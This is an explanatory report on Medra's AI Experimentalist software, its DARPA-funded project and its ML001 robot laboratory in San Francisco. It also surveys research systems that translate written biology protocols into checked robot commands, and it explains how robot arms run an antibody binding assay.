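# Medra's AI Experimentalist and its DARPA-funded autonomous laboratory project

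## What did Medra announce in June 2026?

Medra, a San Francisco company that builds robots and software for running biology experiments, announced a product and a government project in a press release on 24 June 2026. The product, the AI Experimentalist, is software that takes a research goal in ordinary language, plans experiments to reach it, has robots carry them out and revises the plan from the results. The project has funding from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for high-risk research for the US military. Medra said that in this project it is improving its platform's ability to turn scientists' goals, and instructions written for people, into experiments that machines can run.

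The two announcements overlap because Medra says the AI Experimentalist already turns goals into runnable experiments and that the DARPA project will advance this ability. Both can be true, since software may handle simple experiments better than hard ones. But Medra did not give a success rate or the number of completed experiments, so outsiders cannot judge how far along the work is. It also did not disclose the size of DARPA's award or the length of the project.

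### A binding test from start to finish

An antibody is a protein that sticks to one particular molecule, its target. The immune system makes antibodies against germs. Drug companies make them too, because an antibody that attaches to the right protein on a virus or a tumour cell can block it or mark it for destruction. Researchers therefore need to find out early whether a candidate binds its target at all.

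A computer can predict whether an antibody will bind to its target, but someone has to make the antibody and bring it into contact with the target to test the prediction. This happens in a wet lab, a laboratory where people or machines handle liquids, cells and chemicals. The test is an assay, a procedure that measures one property of a sample. In a common binding assay, a scientist coats the bottom of small plastic wells with the target protein, adds the antibody, waits, and washes away whatever has not stuck. The scientist then adds a second molecule that attaches to antibodies and gives off colour or light, which shows that the antibody has bound to the target.

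The written protocol specifies how much liquid goes into each well, how long to wait, and how many times to wash. Washing too hard can strip off an antibody that binds, while washing too gently can leave every well glowing. A dark well may mean that the antibody doesn't bind, but it can also result from hard washing or from protein that clumped in the tube because nobody mixed it properly. To tell these cases apart, scientists run samples with known results alongside the new ones. They may adjust a protocol many times before they trust it, in a process called assay development.

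An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools and reacting to what they return. For the binding test, the tools might include a search of published papers, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and a queue of jobs for robots. In most laboratories, a person reads the results off the instrument, thinks them over and changes the protocol for the following day. In a closed loop, the results go straight back to the software, which uses them to choose the next experiment.

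Lee, Medra's founder and chief executive, described one such loop to a reporter who visited the company in April. According to Core Memory's *A Hundred Robots Are Running A Bio Lab*, a customer's antibodies showed no binding, the software proposed an extra mixing step, and binding rose to more than 70%. This is a single success, chosen and reported by the company selling the system, but it shows what Medra wants the loop to do.

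In an autonomous laboratory, machines run the experiments and software chooses at least some of them. Medra's is one of several. Riddle (2026) reported in *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* that the builders of these laboratories want robots to take over the slowest and most laborious parts of a researcher's job. In *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, Sisson (2026) describes work ranging from battery chemistry to cancer therapies and asks whether anyone can trust the machines to get it right.

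### The parts, and who can use them

Medra sells a platform called the Physical AI Scientist, which combines the AI Experimentalist software with the Physical AI Lab. The lab consists of robots, cameras and the software that controls them. In the binding test, the AI Experimentalist would read the literature, choose the antibody concentrations and write the protocol. The Physical AI Lab would then fill and wash the wells and return the measurements, which the AI Experimentalist would use to decide what to change. Medra says experiments can run this way with minimal human intervention while scientists stay in control of the research goals.

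Medra describes the platform as having a "model-agnostic agentic harness". A harness is the software around a language model that gives it tools, memory and rules, and "model-agnostic" means that Medra can swap in a different language model when a better one comes out. The company also uses several agents that share the work, and specialised prediction models. The harness lets Medra benefit from other companies' progress in AI without paying to train a large model itself. This fits the plan Lee described in a February 2026 interview, which was to spend the company's new money on a laboratory and on generating data rather than on training foundation models (TBPN Digest, *Medra raises $52M Series A to build autonomous AI scientists*, 2026).

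Medra Lab 001 (ML001) is the company's own robot laboratory in San Francisco. Customers can use the AI Experimentalist through a Physical AI Lab on their own premises or remotely through ML001, where Medra's robots do the work. A customer with an on-site lab could use the whole platform without sending samples to ML001.

Access is narrow for now. The projects are in closed beta, a trial open only to users whom the company has picked. Medra says that these users come from universities, drug and biotechnology companies, and government, but DARPA is the only one it named in June. It listed four fields of work at ML001:

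- antibody discovery, the search for antibodies that bind a chosen target
- protein engineering, which alters proteins to make them work better or differently
- gene editing, which changes the DNA of cells
- cell biology, the study of how cells grow and behave

Medra said ML001 is "running and developing" assays in these fields, so some of the tests were not ready yet, but it did not specify which. Little seems to have come out since. In early November 2026, the newest item on Simplify's *Medra*, a profile on a jobs site that also collects company news, was still a reprint of the June release.

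### From cell-culture boxes to ML001

Michelle Lee trained as a chemical engineer and finished a doctorate in robotics at Stanford in 2021. New York University offered her a faculty post with almost $1 million to start a laboratory. Investors were offering about three quarters of that sum for a share of a company, she recalled in a Stanford eCorner talk, *From Conviction to Company* (2023). She asked the university for a year's delay and later resigned the post. She was convinced when a customer signed a contract for a robot system that she had not begun to build. The contract was worth six figures, Core Memory reports, and her sales material was slides with photographs of a robot arm borrowed from a friend. Medra gives 2022 as its founding year, though Simplify lists 2021.

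The early pitch was that robots would do the bench work and leave the thinking to people. Lee told the Stanford audience that robots could pipette (move small measured amounts of liquid) overnight and at weekends, so scientists could "just focus on science". She also warned that robotics companies fail when their technology doesn't generalise, because each new customer then needs another team of engineers.

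From 2022 to 2024, Lee tried to build a standard box for cell culture, the growing of cells outside the body, that she could sell to many laboratories, but every laboratory wanted the work done differently. She ended all the pilots in 2024 and rebuilt the hardware and software so that Medra could reconfigure them for each customer.

The company began talking publicly about the rebuilt system in September 2025. Three months later it raised $52 million in a round led by the investment firm Human Capital, bringing its total funding to $63 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Medra Raises $52 Million to Speed Drug Discovery With AI Robots* (2025). By then it had also signed an agreement with the drug company Genentech to work on early drug discovery. The money was meant to pay for Medra's own laboratory. Malone Méndez (2026), in *AI firm Medra grabs SoMa industrial lease for research lab*,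 reported in February that Medra had leased a three-storey, 38,000-square-foot industrial building and planned to put 100 robots in it. Medra says it built the laboratory, ML001, there in 77 days. When ML001 opened on 21 April 2026, Medra had 45 staff, up from 15 the previous November.

In December, Medra expected ML001 to be one of the largest autonomous laboratories in the United States. Its invitation to a preview promised "the largest autonomous lab in the country", and Medra repeated the claim in June without saying how it measured size. The largest lab could differ depending on whether the measure is floor area, number of robots or completed experiments. Sacra's *Lila Sciences*, a profile of a rival, says Lila's first facility had run hundreds of thousands of AI-directed experiments by October 2025. Lila was also constructing a 200,000-square-foot building, which it planned to open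 in the third quarter of 2026, so Medra's lead in floor area was likely to be short.

### Old parts under new names

Most of what Medra launched in June had a predecessor. The names changed as follows.

| Date | Software that plans and interprets | Robots and their control software | The two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Scientific AI | Physical AI | Continuous Science Platform |
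| December 2025 to May 2026 | Scientific AI | Physical AI | Physical AI Scientist |
| June 2026 | AI Experimentalist | Physical AI Lab | Physical AI Scientist platform |

Descriptions of the planning software expanded over the same months. In September 2025, Medra described Scientific AI as a set of models that analyse the robots' records alongside laboratory notebooks and published papers, and suggest what to do next. In its December funding release, Medra said the software interprets results and helps improve protocols. In press coverage of the funding, SiliconANGLE's *Medra, a developer of AI-powered lab robots and scientists* (2025) says that it also designs experiments, and IT Digest's *Medra Secures $52M Series A to Build Autonomous “Physical AI Scientist” Platform* says that it both designs experiments and generates hypotheses.

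According to Core Memory, by April the software could rewrite a protocol either on its own or after a person approved the change. A week after ML001 opened, Giguère (2026), in *How Medra built the largest autonomous lab in the United States*, credited the laboratory with searching published papers, planning and carrying out experiments, interpreting the data and choosing the next step. This list nearly matches the product Medra announced eight weeks later, in June. Giguère writes for Robotiq, which supplies the robots' grippers and has reasons to be enthusiastic, but he is unlikely to have invented the list. Medra's job advertisement *Lab Operations* (2026), posted on 13 May, still used the old names.

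The AI Experimentalist very probably grew out of Scientific AI. Medra did not mention that name in June or explain what had changed, and the software may well have improved considerably in between. The DARPA project and the separate product name for the planning software were clearly new. Lee had already said in February that partners such as Genentech could run experiments in-house or send them to Medra, so two-way access was not new. People are also still involved in the work, as Medra has advertised for a *Scientist, Cell Biology & Antibody Engineering* to design, carry out and interpret antibody screening.

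The biotechnology industry's BIO convention may have influenced the timing of Medra's announcement. On 23 June, during the convention, NVIDIA (2026) launched a toolkit that lets AI agents call programs for tasks such as predicting protein structures, and named Medra among the laboratory companies connecting to it. HighRes, an older automation company on the same list, used the occasion to offer its own software as the link between any AI system and laboratory machines. HighRes leaves the planning to other companies' AI, whereas Medra sells the planner and the robots together.

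### The case that testing is the bottleneck

Lee argued for the product in June by saying that AI models are getting better at proposing new molecules, so "the bottleneck in science is shifting toward the ability to validate those predictions". She added that robots alone won't fix this, because developing an assay and tuning its settings often takes months. Suppose tuning a binding assay takes twelve weeks and the screening that follows takes two. Robots that screen twice as fast would save one week, while software that halves the tuning time would save six.

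The first half of the argument is well supported. NVIDIA says that agents using its toolkit can cut the computer screening of possible drugs from days to minutes. *Robot arms create an antibody*, in The Pharmaceutical Journal, describes how the company Absci used AI to design an antibody against a deep crevice in HIV that the body's own antibodies could not reach. The evidence for the design came from preliminary screening, which showed that the antibody binds several subtypes of the virus.

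Many of the people who call testing the bottleneck have something to sell. In Scientist Live's *A look at Nuclera’s new antibody triage service*, Michael Chen blames the cost of producing antibodies and checking their binding, but he is the chief executive of Nuclera, which sells antibody screening. Patrick Hsu, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the Arc Institute, a research organisation, said much the same about AI predictions in general, but in Medra's own funding release. Zitnik (2026) makes a more detached version of the argument in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, which compares biomedicine with mathematics. A program can check a candidate solution in mathematics almost for free, so an AI system can try huge numbers of them, whereas each test in biomedicine is slow and costly.

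The bottleneck is more severe for some experiments than others. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *New deep screening technique enables rapid discovery of high-affinity antibodies* describes a method that turns billions of clusters of DNA into antibodies on the surface of a sequencing machine's glass chip, where researchers can test them in bulk. Robot arms add little for binding questions that suit such a machine. Lee's case is stronger for the many assays that still need manual work and months of adjustment.

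Faster testing would directly address only some of the delays in developing new medicines. The COVID vaccines came nearly 40 years after the first laboratory-made mRNA. In 2023 Lee blamed repetitive bench work for that delay, but researchers also had to find out how to get mRNA into cells and how to stop the immune system from reacting to it. In December 2025 Medra said a new medicine takes 10 to 15 years and more than $2 billion because discovery and preclinical work are slow. But trials in patients account for much of that time and money, and a faster laboratory can shorten them only indirectly, by sending better candidates into them.

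Zitnik adds that each biomedical test is only partly informative, and running tests faster does not change that. For example, an antibody that binds to a purified protein in a plastic well may still fail to reach a tumour, or may bind to healthy tissue on the way.

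## How does the AI Experimentalist turn a research goal into a runnable experiment?

Medra says the AI Experimentalist reviews the literature, designs experiments, coordinates the wet lab, analyses results and refines the protocol for the next run. It has published little detail about these five stages. But several research groups have described systems that do parts of the same job, and their papers show what the stages involve and why so much of the effort goes into turning written instructions into robot commands.

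If a scientist asked which of 40 new antibodies bind a certain protein, the software would look for papers reporting binding measurements for that protein or a close relative, and pick out the conditions that worked. It would then design the experiment, including how many times to repeat each measurement and which wells to set aside for controls, the samples with known results. Next, it would turn the design into an ordered list of jobs for particular machines. If the controls failed, the other readings would be unreliable, and the software would have to revise the protocol.

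Reading the literature alone takes several programs. NVIDIA's *Biomedical AIQ Research Agent*, a published design for a literature agent, includes software that finds the tables and graphics on a page, software that matches passages to a question and re-ranks the matches, and a language model that reasons about their contents. The tables matter because they often contain an experiment's concentrations and waiting times.

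A model can also design experiments without looking anything up. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, OpenAI's GPT-5 relied only on its training, with no example reactions, to propose its first recipes for making a protein outside living cells. Each design had to pass a schema, a fixed list of required entries and permitted values, before the laboratory company Ginkgo ran it. A schema suits that project because every experiment was a list of ingredients and amounts. Medra's task is wider because its customers describe their goals and protocols in their own words.

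### The software around the model

One of the harness's main jobs is to give the language model information about the machines in a particular laboratory, which the model otherwise lacks. Medra's harness is private, but *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) describes another harness in detail. It connects Anthropic's Claude models to the Experiment Orchestration System (EOS), a program that schedules work on laboratory instruments.

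Whenever a scientist types a request, the EOS harness adds a description of the laboratory's devices, the tasks they can do and the settings each task accepts. The model can then call more than 40 tools to read existing protocols, check on a device, submit a job or query past results. Tools that only read information run immediately, but anything that would change the laboratory's state needs the scientist's approval first.

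The descriptions and tools stay in place when the model changes, which makes a "model-agnostic" harness like Medra's practical. Medra would still have to test each new model, because models differ greatly in how well they do this work.

In a "multi-agent architecture" such as Medra's, each agent has its own instructions and does part of the job. *PRISM* (Hsu, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of system with a single model doing everything. In its multi-agent system, one agent searches the web for a procedure and another turns it into numbered steps. A critic then checks for missing information and volumes that don't add up, and a fourth agent corrects the steps and sends them back to the critic.

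The single model did reasonably well on PCR, a method of copying DNA in which the sequence of steps hardly varies. The team of agents was more reliable on Cell Painting, which stains different parts of a cell with several dyes and has many steps that depend on each other's order and timing. But when the work is divided, an early agent's mistake carries through to the later steps unless another agent catches it. In the PCR comparison, Hsu and colleagues scored the answers against one that GPT-5 had produced within the team and a biologist had approved, so a different but equally good protocol could lose marks.

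Medra has not said which language models it uses, how many agents it has, or what each agent does. It has not named the prediction models the agents call or described the form in which protocols reach the robots. It also has not published the checks a protocol must pass before a run, or any test of how accurately its software translates.

### What NVIDIA's toolkit supplies

The BioNeMo Agent Toolkit, which Medra is connecting to its systems, helps with the computing in an experiment but not the bench work. It includes scientific models such as OpenFold3 and Boltz-2, which predict the shapes of proteins. NVIDIA packages these as "NIM microservices", so an agent can call each model through a stable interface without setting up the software behind it. Another component, OpenShell, gives agents a controlled environment for running programs.

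Nemotron is NVIDIA's family of open language models. NVIDIA offers them in the toolkit to do the reasoning, as Claude or GPT models do in other systems. A company can run an open model on its own computers, which appeals to drug companies that want to keep data about unpublished molecules in-house.

The toolkit also contains "skills", which tell an agent what a scientific program is for and what inputs it needs. NVIDIA illustrates the need for them with structure-prediction programs, which work best with an alignment, a table that lines up a protein's sequence with those of related proteins. In a test on a pair of proteins, OpenFold3 and Boltz-2 gave confidence scores of 0.85 and 0.82 out of 1 for the place where the proteins touch when they had the alignment. Without it, OpenFold3's score dropped to 0.14, and Boltz-2's also fell sharply. An agent that left out the alignment would still get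 a predicted structure, but might discard a good antibody as a result.

Medra can connect to the toolkit without using Nemotron. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the tools work with agents built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or NVIDIA, or on a company's own models. Medra's rival Lila says in *Building the Agent Driven Era of Science with NVIDIA BioNeMo Agent Toolkit* that a Nemotron model powers its literature-review tools.

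None of this tells a robot how to wash a plate. The instructions for that usually exist only as prose.

### What a robot still needs to know

Take one line from a binding protocol: "Add the antibody, incubate for an hour at room temperature, wash three times." A trained technician could start straight away, because habit and a look at the bench supply everything the sentence leaves out. Before a robot can start, a person or a program has to settle the following:

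- which container holds the antibody, at what concentration, and how much goes into which wells
- what type of plate it is, since wells differ in depth and spacing
- how far down the tip goes (too high and a drop may cling to the wall, too low and the tip may scrape off the target protein)
- when to throw away a tip and pick up a new one
- what "room temperature" is in degrees, and whether to shake the plate, and how fast
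- which liquid to wash with, how much of it to use, and how long to leave it in the wells
- which instrument does each job, in what order, and how soon after the one before

Timing causes trouble even when the protocol specifies a duration. If a single-tip pipette takes ten seconds per well, the last well on a standard 96-well plate gets its antibody about 16 minutes after the first. If the whole plate is washed an hour after that, the first well will have been exposed to the antibody for 76 minutes and the last for 60. A pipette with eight tips cuts the gap to about two minutes, so the choice of pipette affects how consistently the wells are treated.

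A structured record has a place for each of these decisions. Here is one for the sentence above, with plausible values filled in for illustration:

```
plate: 96-well, flat bottom, coated with target protein
steps:
  - name: add_antibody
    instrument: 8-channel pipette
    source: reservoir 2, antibody at 1 µg/mL
    wells: all
    volume: 100 µL per well
    tip_height: 1 mm above well bottom
    tips: new set for each column
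  - name: incubate
    after: add_antibody
    instrument: plate shaker
    temperature: 22 °C
    duration: 60 min
    shaking: 300 rpm
  - name: wash
    after: incubate
    start_within: 2 min
    instrument: plate washer
    liquid: wash buffer
    volume: 300 µL per well
    soak: 30 s
    cycles: 3
```

The sentence specified only the antibody, the one-hour duration, room temperature and the three washes. Someone had to decide everything else in the record, and a wrong decision may not be obvious from reading it.

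The machines need even more detail than this. *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) translated an instruction to wash four times into 34 device commands: choose a pipette head, fit tips, draw up buffer, release it into the plate, suck it out again, empty it into the waste, and so on. A two-hour incubation needed only four commands: move the plate, set the temperature to 20 °C, wait 7,200 seconds and move the plate back. The 20 °C came from the software's rules, since the protocol specified only "room temperature".

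Researchers created languages for such records long before language models could fill them in. Ananthanarayanan and Thies's *Biocoder* presented a programming library for writing exact biology protocols, which could also convert the code back into readable English. XDL served a similar purpose for chemistry, as did Autoprotocol for remotely operated laboratories. All three needed a person who knew both the experiment and the language. *Expert-level protocol translation for self-driving labs* (2024) divides translation into three stages: structuring the prose, filling in missing details, and linking the protocol's steps so that a laboratory can execute them. The second stage carries the most risk because it adds numbers that the protocol's writer never gave.

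### Four ways to translate a protocol

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, has a robot called Big Kahuna that mixes, heats, stirs and filters chemicals for battery research. Preparing an experiment for it could take weeks because a scientist who knew the chemistry and an engineer who knew the robot had to explain things to each other. PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026) describes AutoLabs, a system meant to replace most of that exchange.

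AutoLabs uses an OpenAI model. A supervisor agent directs specialised sub-agents, which discuss the request with the user, break it into steps and calculate the amounts of each chemical. The system checks and corrects its own work before it produces a file for the robot. PNNL tested it on five experiments of increasing difficulty. The easiest called for different mixtures of naphthalene and methanol in one set of vials, while a harder one involved several sets of vials, a reaction between more than two chemicals, and specified temperatures and stirring speeds. The lead developer, Gihan Panapitiya, says that AutoLabs translated all five successfully. According to *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025), the team compared 20 versions of the architecture on these experiments. The comparison was thorough but covered very few tasks, all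 of them chemistry in vials.

Angelopoulos and colleagues use one agent and a fixed set of checks. The agent writes a protocol as a graph, a diagram whose arrows show which tasks must finish before others can begin. A validation program checks that the devices exist, that no task depends on itself, directly or through other tasks, and that settings and units are within bounds. It returns all the errors together, and the agent fixes them and tries again. The scientist sees the graph on screen and can edit it directly.

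The main test took place in a simulated laboratory that mixed coloured liquids to match a target colour. The agent got 33 of 35 attempts at the main request right first time, and all 30 attempts at three others, for a success rate of 97%. An attempt at the main request took about three minutes and cost 50 cents in model fees. The validation program had to correct something in only about one attempt in ten, so the success rate was mostly due to the model. The program also missed both failures. In one, the agent's computer code lacked a line that loads a required library, and the program did not check that kind of code. In the other, the protocol mixed colours without first fetching a beaker.

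The agent also made mistaken assumptions when given harder requests. Asked to optimise the crystallisation of a drug compound, it aimed only for the largest yield, whereas the original laboratory had also aimed for purity and the removal of impurities. The agent's plan might therefore have produced a lot of impure crystals. In another task, weighing a vial, it chose the right instruments from a list that included irrelevant ones in all ten attempts, but assumed that the balance did not need zeroing. Angelopoulos and colleagues identify such assumptions as the main source of error. When they gave the agent a tool for asking questions, it noticed that the crystallisation request did not include any aims and asked the scientist what they were.

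Choi and colleagues split the work between language models and ordinary code. A parser agent reads the protocol and sorts it into steps for a person, such as diluting the antibody, and steps for the machines. Fixed rules convert the machine steps into commands. A validation agent, which can be a different language model, compares the commands with the original protocol and sends the parser a list of errors. The parser gets up to three attempts.

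They tested seven parsers and three validators on 30 protocols for ELISA, the family of plate tests that includes the antibody binding assay. Human experts had prepared the correct answers. Before any correction, GPT-5 got 99.8% of the details right, GPT-4.1 got 93%, Llama 3.3 got about 20%, and GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest OpenAI model in the test, got 7%. All seven parsers used the same prompt, so the results from a harness that accepts any model will depend on the model chosen. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, and a company building such a system now has stronger parsers to choose from.

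Choi and colleagues also had GPT-5 write the device commands itself. It was slower than the rules and made more mistakes, mostly with pipette tips, plate positions and the order of steps. When the rules generated the commands, nearly all the remaining errors came from how the parser interpreted the text.

They then ran the system on real equipment to measure protein in five batches of serum. The translation passed on the first attempt and the robots completed the run, but the published results are inconsistent. The serum samples had absorbance readings of 0.76 to 0.82, between those of the 10 and 15 µg/mL standards, yet the paper gives their concentrations as 2.2 to 4.5 µg/mL. Either the table leaves out a correction or the final calculation was wrong. The validator could not have caught the inconsistency because it compared commands with a protocol and had no access to the results.

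The most formal approach uses a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions for a machine and rejects code that breaks the rules of its language. *Towards autonomous biology* introduces the Biology Protocol Language (BPL), in which every quantity has a unit and every reagent has a physical form. The compiler tracks what each container holds, so it could reject, before the experiment starts, a protocol that tries to take 300 µL from a well containing 100 µL. A language model with 30 billion parameters, modest by current standards, writes the BPL code and fixes the errors the compiler reports until none are left.

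The developers tried this on 300 *Nature Protocols* papers and obtained an overall fidelity score of 95.1 against the originals. Bota Biosciences (2026), the company behind BPL, gives 95.1% as the first-pass result and says that two rounds of feedback raised it to 98.6%. Protocols could still contain errors at these scores. If the score counts details, a protocol with 60 of them would have about three wrong on average after the first pass. The test also treats the published paper as correct, so a translation that repeated a mistake in the paper would be scored as accurate. The developers also tested some protocols in the laboratory and found that one BPL file gave reproducible results both by hand and with a liquid handler, a machine that moves measured volumes between tubes and plates.

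*Culsma* presents a formal language that competes with BPL and is meant to let a bench scientist read and verify the same protocol that an automated system runs. A laboratory that adopts either language still needs software to connect it to the laboratory's machines.

### Checking by rules and checking by a second model

Each of these systems has some way to catch a bad translation before it reaches the robots. Fixed rules and language models tend to catch different mistakes, as a few errors in the binding protocol show.

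| Error | Fixed rules | A second language model |
|---|---|---|
| The pipette draws more liquid than the well holds | Catch it, if they track volumes | May miss it, since it must keep count through many steps |
| The plate gets two washes where the text asked for three | Miss it, since two is a valid number | Should catch it by comparing with the text |
| The hour becomes 60 seconds | Miss it, unless a limit rules it out | Should catch it |
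| A tip goes from an antibody well into an antibody-free control | Catch it only if someone wrote that rule | May catch it if it recognises the purpose of the control |
| The original text gives the wrong concentration | Miss it, unless a limit rules it out | May notice that the number is unusual |

Rules always produce the same result for the same protocol, and an engineer can read them to see what they cover. A language model can compare meanings, but it can also approve nonsense. In the ELISA test, GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick barely helped as validators because they passed too many faulty translations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much stricter, and its feedback raised two mid-range parsers' accuracy from about 40% to 70–80%.

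Choi and colleagues recommend using a different model to check the parser's work. Their data more clearly support using a stricter validator, because Llama 4 Maverick was no use even when it checked the work of OpenAI's models. Sonnet also made serious mistakes. It eventually passed about 40% of GPT-4.1-nano's protocol translations, although that parser's average accuracy never rose above roughly 13%. Even if every translation Sonnet rejected was entirely wrong, the ones it approved were at most about a third correct on average.

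A combination may work better than either method alone. In *AEGIS*, Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the robot's code and 22 written rules that biologists follow in particular assays. One rule is that a tip that has touched a DNA sample must never touch the PCR control that contains no DNA. Code that breaks this rule can pass the robot maker's simulator and run without an error message but still ruin the control. In the binding test, the equivalent mistake would carry antibody into a well that should stay dark.

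The researchers tested the method on 24 robot protocols, after planting one error in each of 13. They scored the results with F1, which reaches 1 only when a checker finds every error and raises no false alarms. The model and the rules together scored 0.97, higher than either the model alone or a simple program that applied the rules without a model. An open model did as well as the best commercial one. Two of the 11 protocols that were supposed to be correct, taken from the robot maker's published examples, reused tips wrongly. But every planted error broke one of the 22 rules, so the score measures how well the system enforces known rules and gives little idea of how it would handle mistakes the rules don't cover.

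All these checks can fail when the original protocol is wrong. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LabCompiler*, point out that even a perfect translator will then produce valid code for an invalid experiment. Their system checks the protocol for faults before translating it. One agent proposes the smallest repair it can, and a check confirms that the repair fixes the problem and leaves the rest of the protocol unchanged. The system stops after 12 failed revisions. If the available evidence can't resolve an ambiguity, the system refers it to a person.

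To test LabCompiler's repairs, the researchers damaged 2,000 sound protocols. They changed values (an incubation at 37 °C became one at 4 °C), deleted necessary steps, made distant steps contradict each other, or replaced exact amounts with phrases like "an appropriate amount". They report that LabCompiler corrected errors better than leading language models working without it. Replacing exact amounts makes for an awkward test because the text no longer contains the right number. A system can score well by filling in the usual value, but it shouldn't do that for an experiment that departs from the usual.

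LabCompiler can also handle protocols that a laboratory can only partly automate. It first describes the experiment using a set of 26 standard actions, such as transferring liquid or reading a plate, without naming any machine. It then groups related actions and looks for a suitable device among the 45 it supports. If it finds none, it assigns the step to a person. So the same binding protocol could use a plate washer in one laboratory and a technician with a pipette in another.

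### Rehearsing the run

Medra simulates a customer's first experiment before running it. The customer describes the protocol, instruments, supplies and number of samples. According to Core Memory, an agent asks questions and then builds the simulation from a JSON file, a text file of labelled values much like the record above. The software works out a good layout for the equipment and runs the protocol virtually.

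The questions may be the most valuable part, because the EOS agent often went wrong by assuming an answer. They matter more at Medra than in a laboratory that repeats a few standard tests. More than 85% of Medra's customers bring a request it has never handled before, so a rule written for one customer's assay may not cover the next customer's.

Hsu and colleagues describe in more detail what a virtual run can catch. They built a digital twin, a virtual copy of their laboratory, in NVIDIA's Omniverse simulation software. An instruction such as "seal the plate" omits several steps: an arm must first fetch the plate, carry it to the sealing machine and put it down in the right orientation. If the protocol sends a plate into a machine whose door is still shut, the simulation exposes the error and the language model rewrites the sequence. The team later ran a PCR protocol on real robots, but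 tested Cell Painting only in simulation.

Simulation is becoming a standard feature of commercial equipment too. Opentrons, which makes low-cost liquid handlers, planned to release a tool in April 2026 that lets scientists step through protocols of 10,000 or more robot actions. The Robot Report quotes Opentrons' chief executive as saying the tool covers protocols for one robot model, the Opentrons Flex. Medra has a harder job because its arms work with many instruments that other companies designed for human hands. Medra hasn't published how closely its simulation matches the real laboratory.

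The behavior of the liquid is the hardest thing to simulate. Setty and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the digital twin, note that the twin shows arms and plates moving but leaves out what happens inside a pipette tip. A simulation of that kind can confirm that an arm reaches every well, but the protocol can still fail if the antibody has settled at the bottom of its tube. The Medra customer whose antibodies needed an extra mixing step had a similar problem, which became apparent only after the robots had run the experiment.

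## How do the robots in ML001 carry out an experiment?

After the software checks a protocol, robots carry it out at the bench. Mahajan (2026), in *Heuristics for lab robotics and where its future may go*, divides laboratory robots into boxes and arms. A box is a closed machine built for one kind of task, such as moving liquid or staining tissue. ML001 mainly uses arms, which are general-purpose robots that pick things up, move them and put them down. With the right gripper and software, an arm can use equipment designed for human hands.

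### Boxes and arms

The typical box is the liquid handler, and models found in many laboratories cost $40,000 to $100,000. Mahajan's example of a good job for one is testing 10,000 possible cancer drugs at eight concentrations each, which means putting a few microlitres of the right liquid into each of 80,000 wells. A trained person with a single-tip pipette takes perhaps 15 seconds per transfer and would need about two weeks without sleep. A liquid handler can fill many wells at once and stays equally accurate throughout.

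Preparation is the hard part, because an engineer has to fill in details that the written protocol leaves out and tune a dozen or more settings for each liquid, such as how fast to draw it up and how long to pause before releasing it. Water is easy, but glycerol, a syrupy liquid that laboratories add to proteins before freezing them, takes a lot of trial and error. Mahajan supposes that a moderately complex protocol takes an engineer 40 hours to prepare, at $100 an hour. That $4,000 comes to 40 cents a run over 10,000 runs, but $80 a run over 50. After talking to automation engineers, he concluded that they could automate nearly everything in an average wet lab, but that most protocols don't run often enough to be worth automating.

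A box also works only inside its own casing, so someone has to carry the plate from the liquid handler to the incubator and then to the machine that reads it. A robot arm can do this instead. Engineers call a group of boxes joined by arms and scheduling software a workcell. The UR5, an arm common in laboratories, costs $25,000 to $35,000, reaches about 85 centimetres and lifts five kilograms. Car factories and warehouses also buy arms, which pays for improvements that laboratories could not fund alone.

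In a conventional workcell, robot arms only move plates between the instruments that carry out the experiment. Ginkgo, the company that ran GPT-5's protein experiments, builds its laboratories this way. Each of its carts holds one instrument, an arm and a length of magnetic track that takes samples to the next cart, according to SynBioBeta's *Biomanufacturing Scale Up*. The design works well when samples sit in standard plates and every instrument accepts commands from software, but many instruments don't. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots make and test new materials, researchers once had to attach a fake finger to a machine so that the robots could start it, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*

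Besides carrying labware, Medra's arms grip pipettes, open centrifuges and close doors, so a customer can keep the instruments it already trusts. In its December 2025 funding release, Medra called existing laboratory automation "brittle, inflexible, and dependent on scientist intervention". That description fits a liquid handler whose protocol changes every week, but not one that fills the same plates all year. A large liquid handler would still be much faster for the 80,000-well test, because it fills 96 or 384 wells at a time, while an arm holding a hand pipette fills at most 12.

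### An antibody's route through the building

Medra's previous laboratory had a handful of robots in training and covered 4,000 square feet, about a tenth of the space in ML001. Medra says construction took 77 days, and Giguère says it took under 90. By Medra's figure, work began in early February at the latest, which is consistent with reports of the lease that month.

Core Memory's reporter saw about a hundred arms on the third floor, each beside a different instrument, but a week later Giguère wrote of "hundreds of robots". The lower number is more believable for the opening, since it comes from a visit and matches the 100 robots Medra planned in February. Medra may have added more since then.

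The arms come from a company that supplies Toyota's factories. Medra fits every arm with the same gripper, the Robotiq 2F-140, which handles tubes, plates and pipettes without changing tools and adjusts its force to the object. Each arm has a camera near the gripper, each bench has cameras, and nine other sensors monitor the work. Medra has not published a complete run, but Core Memory describes enough of the equipment to trace most of the steps in an antibody binding test.

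Before the test can start, a person must unpack and load the plates and pipette tips. A small wheeled robot then circles the third floor, carrying tip racks, sealed plates and labelled bags to the robot arms that use them. The reporter saw chairs still turning after the robot had clipped them.

If some of the antibody has clumped in its tube, a technician would spin the tube in a centrifuge to drive the clumps to the bottom. The technician would put a second tube of equal weight on the opposite side of the rotor, the part that spins, because an unbalanced rotor shakes and can wreck the machine. A centrifuge built for automation stops its rotor in a known position, so a robot can find the slots at fixed coordinates, but the rotor of an ordinary centrifuge can stop at any angle. At ML001, the arm's wrist camera reads the rotor's angle, and the software uses that angle to balance the load.

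Next, the arm picks up a pipette and pushes it into a plastic tip. Sometimes the tip doesn't stick. If the arm continued without one, the well would get no antibody and would stay dark, as it would if the antibody didn't bind. ML001's system detects the missing tip and sends a notification.

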